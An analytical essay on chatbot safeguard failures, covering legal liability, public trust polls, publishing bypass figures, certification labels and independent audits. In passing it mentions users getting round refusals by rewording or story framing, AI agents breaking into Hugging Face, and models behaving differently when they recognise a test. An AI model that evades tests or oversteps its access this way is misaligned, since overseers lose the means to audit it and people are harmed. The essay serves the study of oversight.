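When someone deliberately misuses a chatbot to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the attacker is responsible. A court may agree, because the attacker chose to commit the crime, often after lying to the chatbot about his purpose. This defence is stronger when the crime was hard to foresee. It is therefore weaker when the safeguard that failed was built to stop attackers, since the developer can hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable.

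OpenAI's defence in the Raine case differs because it accuses the user himself, who was 16, of misuse. His parents can reply that a developer should expect some distressed teenagers to ignore its rules. American courts often reduce damages in proportion to the victim's fault, so even a partly successful defence could lower what a family receives.

Causation may be the harder obstacle. Suppose 100 people carry out attacks after getting help from a chatbot, and 70 of them would have done the same damage without it, so the chatbot made the difference in 30 attacks. If nothing distinguishes one attack from another, each victim can show only a 30% chance that the chatbot made the difference in her case. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 100 victims could lose. If the chatbot had made the difference in 70 attacks, all 100 victims could win, and the developer would pay for 30 attacks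 that would have happened anyway.

For this reason, Anthropic's objection that GAO's covert tests did not measure what a chatbot adds to other sources would be a serious argument in court. Causation is easier to prove in a case like Wan's, where the family can point to a dated schedule and the doses she took. But OpenAI could still argue that her illness might have killed her even on the full dose.

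Developers can also point out that imperfect safeguards are worth having. If a safeguard stops 90 of 100 attackers, the victims of the other ten can sue, but the people it protected will never know they were in danger. Treating every successful attack as proof of a defect would give the developer no credit for the attacks it prevented. The developer might respond by withdrawing useful features or refusing far more requests from innocent people.

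This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not excuse a safeguard that was much weaker than it needed to be. Courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. The large differences between models in FAR.AI's tests could help a victim, because a competitor's stronger safeguards are evidence that better ones were possible.

### Does it help to have relied on a refusal?

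If a chatbot refuses a request but later grants a reworded version, the refusal can help a claimant by showing that the developer recognised the danger. It also suggests that blocking the request was technically possible, which is close to what the Wan family argues about copyright.

A chatbot's refusals may also shape what people can reasonably expect of it. An ordinary consumer who has seen it refuse every dangerous request might expect it to refuse strangers too. California's consumer-expectation test and the European directive both give such expectations some weight, and the directive specifically mentions how a product is presented. However, the European standard is what the public is entitled to expect, so a court would not simply adopt one user's belief. If newspapers have widely reported that people get round safeguards, the developer can argue that nobody was entitled to expect perfect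 safeguards.

Another rule in American law fits the teacher's situation well. Someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if people relied on the protection and were harmed as a result. Suppose her school cancelled its own security training because the developer had assured schools that its safeguards would stop attackers. An injured pupil could argue that the school's reliance on this assurance left her less safe than if the developer had promised nothing. The pupil would need more evidence than three refusals. "I can't assist with that" answers one request, and a court would probably want a clearer assurance about other people's requests, such as a statement in the developer's advertising.

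Refusals can also hurt a claimant, especially if she is the user, because the developer can present them as warnings she ignored. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family had alleged that he could get around such responses by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI can use the messages as evidence that it took care and that he disregarded its advice, while his parents can use them as evidence that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation. A jury would have to choose between these accounts on more than the number of warnings.

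An injured third party usually saw no refusal, so she can't claim that one misled her or be blamed for ignoring one. Negligence and product liability do not generally require her to have relied on anything, so her case depends on how strong the safeguards were and what caused her injury. Whether anyone's trust was warranted may never come up.

### Blaming the nearest person

When a system fails, people often blame whoever was operating it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who had little control over what happened, instead takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

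In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and its weak supervision of drivers, whose job was to sit for hours watching a car that usually drove itself.

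Schools could put the teacher in the same position. Suppose her head teacher gives her an AI agent to update pupils' records and tells her to check everything it does. The agent makes 600 changes in an afternoon, which would take her five hours to check even at 30 seconds each. One of the changes reveals a pupil's new address to a violent parent. The developer's terms make the school responsible for reviewing the agent's work, and the school's policy gives that responsibility to the teacher.

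## Ways to make public trust follow the strength of the safeguards

If the head teacher had known how often the AI agent made mistakes, she might not have let it change 600 records in one afternoon. People can learn about a system's weaknesses by seeing it fail, by reading test results, or by listening to experts who have checked it. Developers could also describe those weaknesses in the system's refusal messages.

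### Learning from failures

People trust a system less after they see it make a mistake, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how bad the system is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues showed 364 people 14 images each, with a program's verdict on every image. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The program either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous. That mistake was severe or minor, and it came first, last or somewhere in between.

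Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the program made a severe mistake on the last image. It was 3.35 when the mistake on the last image was minor. Trust could also recover after an early mistake. One participant first thought the program was bad because it got the first image wrong, but ended up calling it "surprisingly really good".

Every program that made a mistake got 13 of its 14 images right, wherever the mistake fell, so someone who trusts a program less because its mistake came last is reacting to something with almost no bearing on its accuracy. Reacting to severity makes more sense, since a severe mistake does more damage. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit people's reactions to the timing of mistakes by arranging for a session to end well. Companies may get a similar benefit from announcing improvements after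 a bad report. All four companies in GAO's covert tests responded that their products had since improved. That may be true, but it also means readers hear the good news last.

The effect of timing needs confirmation. The experiment had 16 groups of only about 23 people each. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the effect of timing only just remained statistically significant, and the extra damage from mistakes that were both late and severe was no longer significant.

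Older studies of machines also had conflicting results. According to Freel and colleagues, one found that a robot lost more trust by failing at the end of a task, while another found that severe mistakes did the most harm at the beginning. In a third, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophe.

For chatbots, the bigger problem is that this experiment tested only false alarms, which resemble refusing a chemistry student's innocent question. A bypass is a missed danger, and Freel and colleagues left those out because people had reacted to them differently in earlier work. Their participants also saw the mistake happen, whereas the teacher will never see her chatbot help an attacker.

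### Polls after the summer's incidents

The public can still learn about hidden failures from the news, and there was plenty of such news in the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If people had trusted AI too much before then, their trust should have fallen.

The polls don't clearly show that it did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the margin of error as 3 percentage points. The margin for a change between two polls of that size is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so chance could explain the rise. The August poll also came after the break-in, so it is a poor baseline.

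Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better comparison because its two polls came out in March and at the end of September. In the second, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in the first. Yet a September YouGov poll is headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both could be right, since people may worry more about AI's effect on the world without expecting it to change their own lives.

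Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup compared one year with the next, so this drop cannot be attributed to the summer's incidents.

Meanwhile, the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*). Reliance can evidently grow while trust stays low, so usage figures are a poor substitute for asking people what they believe about the safeguards.

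Few people had experienced a failure themselves. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Most people would have known about the summer's failures only from the news, which also covered a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the danger to humanity and AI companies' calls for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the story about the slowdown. Even a sharp fall in trust might have been a response to these warnings rather than to the failures.

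None of these questions was about how likely a chatbot is to stop an attacker. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked which of two threats worried people more: 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. GAO published its report on its covert tests on 18 November, after all of these polls. To find out whether the next such report changes people's trust, pollsters will have to ask about safeguards before it appears.

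### Publishing failure figures

News of failures depends on what journalists happen to find. Developers or testers could instead regularly publish test results, for example: "In October, 100 people each spent a day trying to get bomb-making instructions from this chatbot. Ten succeeded." Readers could then compare the results with their own guesses about how well the safeguards work.

Whether readers can use such a figure depends partly on its form. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test. People reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and about 46% when they used counts, such as "8 of every 10 women". Reading a single total is easier than solving those problems, but the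 results suggest that "ten of 100 testers" is a better choice than "0.5% of requests". The percentage could also lead readers to confuse requests with attackers.

Developers may fear losing the public's confidence if they are candid. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across five experiments with 5,780 people, giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced trust only slightly. That is some reassurance, but learning that an unemployment figure is imprecise is much less alarming than learning that ten strangers got bomb-making instructions from a chatbot. Trust in the chatbot might fall a long way, which would be appropriate if it had been too high.

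A more serious objection is that failure figures help attackers. How much they help depends on what the developer publishes:

| Information | Value to the public | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of testers who got a harmful answer | Shows how often determined people succeed | Suggests whether it is worth trying |
| Time or money needed for a reliable bypass | Allows a comparison between systems | Identifies the weakest system |
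| Share of innocent requests refused | Shows what the safeguards cost honest users | Almost none |
| Days taken to fix a reported bypass | Shows how long a copied method might work | Shows how quickly to use one |
| The requests that worked | Almost none | A working method |

Only the last row has to stay secret. The second row is the hardest case, because an attacker who reads that one chatbot costs $58 to bypass and another more than $14,200 knows which to attack first. FAR.AI named the models in its tests anyway. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. This gave attackers less help but left readers with no reason to trust any of the four more than the others.

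Naming the models seems better on balance. An attacker can find the weakest chatbot by trying several, while a school cannot do this safely or cheaply, so the school gains more from the information. Testers can also give a developer time to repair a weakness before they publish it. Security researchers often allow about 90 days for flaws in ordinary software. Waiting does not help with copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

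Published figures can also mislead if the developer chooses who does the testing. Suppose it hires 100 students for an hour each and truthfully announces that nobody got past the safeguards. An expert with a weekend might still do it. Readers need to know who the testers were and how long they had, and figures for different chatbots are comparable only if those conditions were the same.

### Rankings and labels

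Most people will not read test conditions, so someone has to turn the results into a form they will notice. The public seems to have little idea which developers have better safeguards. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 American voters in May. In it, 59% chose none or were unsure when asked which of eight companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%.

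Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably on the whole, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably. They seem to have been judging familiar products more than safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests two months later, the safeguards on Google's model were far easier to bypass than those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Developing AI responsibly involves more than stopping attackers, so the voters were not necessarily wrong. Veleonis also advises organisations on public opinion, so it benefits if they think public opinion is a problem for them.

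A simple public grade can change how customers and businesses behave. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Inspection scores also rose. Jin and Leslie reported fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness as well, but Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) showed that this result did not hold up, partly because there had been a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grading began.

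Unlike a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant, a chatbot customer who chooses stronger safeguards mostly protects strangers rather than herself, and she may have to put up with more refusals. Rankings may therefore influence schools, governments and insurers, which have to think about other people's losses, more than they influence individual customers.

Certification labels are simpler still, because a system either has one or it doesn't. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Labels could settle interviewees' worries about data protection more easily than their worries about how well a system works.

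This shows that labels can change how much people trust AI, but not that they bring trust closer to what the safeguards warrant. The survey covered described uses of AI and did not compare labelled systems that worked well with labelled ones that worked badly. A label on Reed, the invented chatbot that stops five attackers in 100, might raise trust as much as a label on Oak, which stops 90.

A similar problem arose with the privacy seal that TRUSTe, an American company, sold to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were low enough for them to get one. In 2014 the FTC alleged that the company had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had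 promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

A good label can also fail if the public doesn't trust the people behind it. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food, which about 88% of surveyed American scientists considered safe. The share of the American public who agreed was 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020. The article argues that most people cannot assess the evidence themselves, so their trust depends on the institutions that develop and regulate a technology. This could be a problem for AI, because people may want safety standards but distrust those who would set or enforce them. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but in the Veleonis survey 83% of voters did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

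### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers see only what a customer sees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies also embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could in principle examine unreleased models, read the company's own failure figures and find out whether anyone acts on them. They might have noticed a hidden restriction like the one in Claude Fable 5 before customers did. How much the public learns depends on whether the evaluators can publish bad news without the company's permission.

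American regulators, for example, have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but the examiners' ratings are confidential, so depositors cannot use them to choose a bank. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. People who work beside a company's staff every day, and need their help to get information, may find it hard to stay critical.

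If AI companies can choose the evaluators, dismiss them and edit what they publish, the public learns only that evaluators exist. They would exist whether the safeguards were strong or weak, so their existence is little reason to trust a chatbot more. The public would learn much more from evaluators with fixed terms and a right to publish.

### What audit rules can add

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes somewhat further. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The FTC could treat it as deceptive if a company told customers it had passed an audit that never took place, but a company that quietly dropped the audit would probably face only embarrassment.

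Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. The 2025 version of California's bill AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register like this could help a school find out who had audited a chatbot, and it would give auditors a reputation to protect. The school could not learn from the register alone how well the chatbot had done.

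An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor checks. A company that is losing money can get a clean audit, because the audit only confirms that its accounts are fair. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan was weak and most attackers got through. To help the teacher, an audit has to measure the commitment she is counting on, and the auditor has to publish the result.

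### When an audit is more than another display

The obvious objection is that labels and audits are only more cues. A badge on the login page would now reassure the teacher, as a refusal did before. Liao and Sundar's point about mental shortcuts applies to badges as much as to polished screens. The teacher probably won't read the audit, and nobody should expect her to.

But a short-cut is not a bad thing if it leads to the right place. What matters is how often weak systems can get the badge. Suppose that 50 of 100 chatbots have strong safeguards and 50 have weak ones, and that all of them apply for a label:

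| | Strong chatbots that get it | Weak chatbots that get it | Share of labelled chatbots that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient label | 49 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 52% |
| Strict label | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 89% |

Someone who sees the lenient label should barely change her mind, since she already knew that half of all chatbots were strong. The strict label is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the tests work. But ten strong chatbots don't get it, and their developers will complain. A certifier that depends on those developers for income will be tempted to give in.

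A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters whether auditors depend on the companies they audit. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI developer could likewise pay into a fund without choosing who tests its model.

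Independent auditors can still get a wrong answer if the test differs from real life. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if no engineer intended this.

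Covert tests through ordinary accounts, like GAO's, come closest to showing how safeguards work in real use, but they have practical problems. Companies' terms often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so private testers risk losing their accounts unless they have permission or legal protection. Testers should also use the kinds of accounts that attackers use, and they have to repeat the tests after each major update. A label earned by one model doesn't show that its replacement's safeguards work, so the label should name the version tested and expire when the developer replaces that version.

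The best evidence that an audit is a real test is that some systems have failed it and their developers lost something as a result. If every large developer passes every year, either all of them have excellent safeguards or the test is too easy, and the public can't tell which. A certifier could help by publishing the names of the systems it turned down, so that people see the failures as well as the successes.

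### Refusals that state their limits

A developer might put a warning that a safeguard can fail in the refusal itself, where users will see it without looking for it. The usual "I can't assist with that" could become "I can't assist with that, but some people have found ways round this safeguard." A more informative version would add the latest independent test result, for example that ten of 100 testers got round the safeguard.

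Nobody in the refusal experiments covered so far saw a message like this. The closest evidence comes from a study of hedged answers, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

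So a few words can reduce misplaced trust, at least in facts that a reader is about to act on. But users may skip a warning about other people's conversations, because they have no decision to make at that moment. Many regular users probably ignore ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. A warning about other conversations would also go mostly to innocent people who have just been refused and are unlikely to be patient. And it might encourage a would-be attacker to keep trying, although he would also learn that 90 of the 100 testers had failed.

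Modest wording is also as easy to copy as a refusal. A developer with terrible safeguards could add "no safeguard is perfect" to every reply and sound more honest than its competitors, and users might then trust it more. A figure from an independent test is harder to fake if readers can check it with the tester. The developer should have the app insert the figure, because a language model may get the number wrong if it writes the warning itself.

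Researchers could use Oak and Reed to test whether any of this works. Without a warning, both groups of volunteers expected their chatbot to stop 90 of 100 attackers. Researchers could add the true figure to each chatbot's refusals and ask again. If Oak's users still answered about 90 and Reed's users now answered about 5, the warning would have made trust follow the safeguards. If both groups dropped to 50, the warning would only have made everyone more suspicious, including Oak's users, whose trust had been about right.
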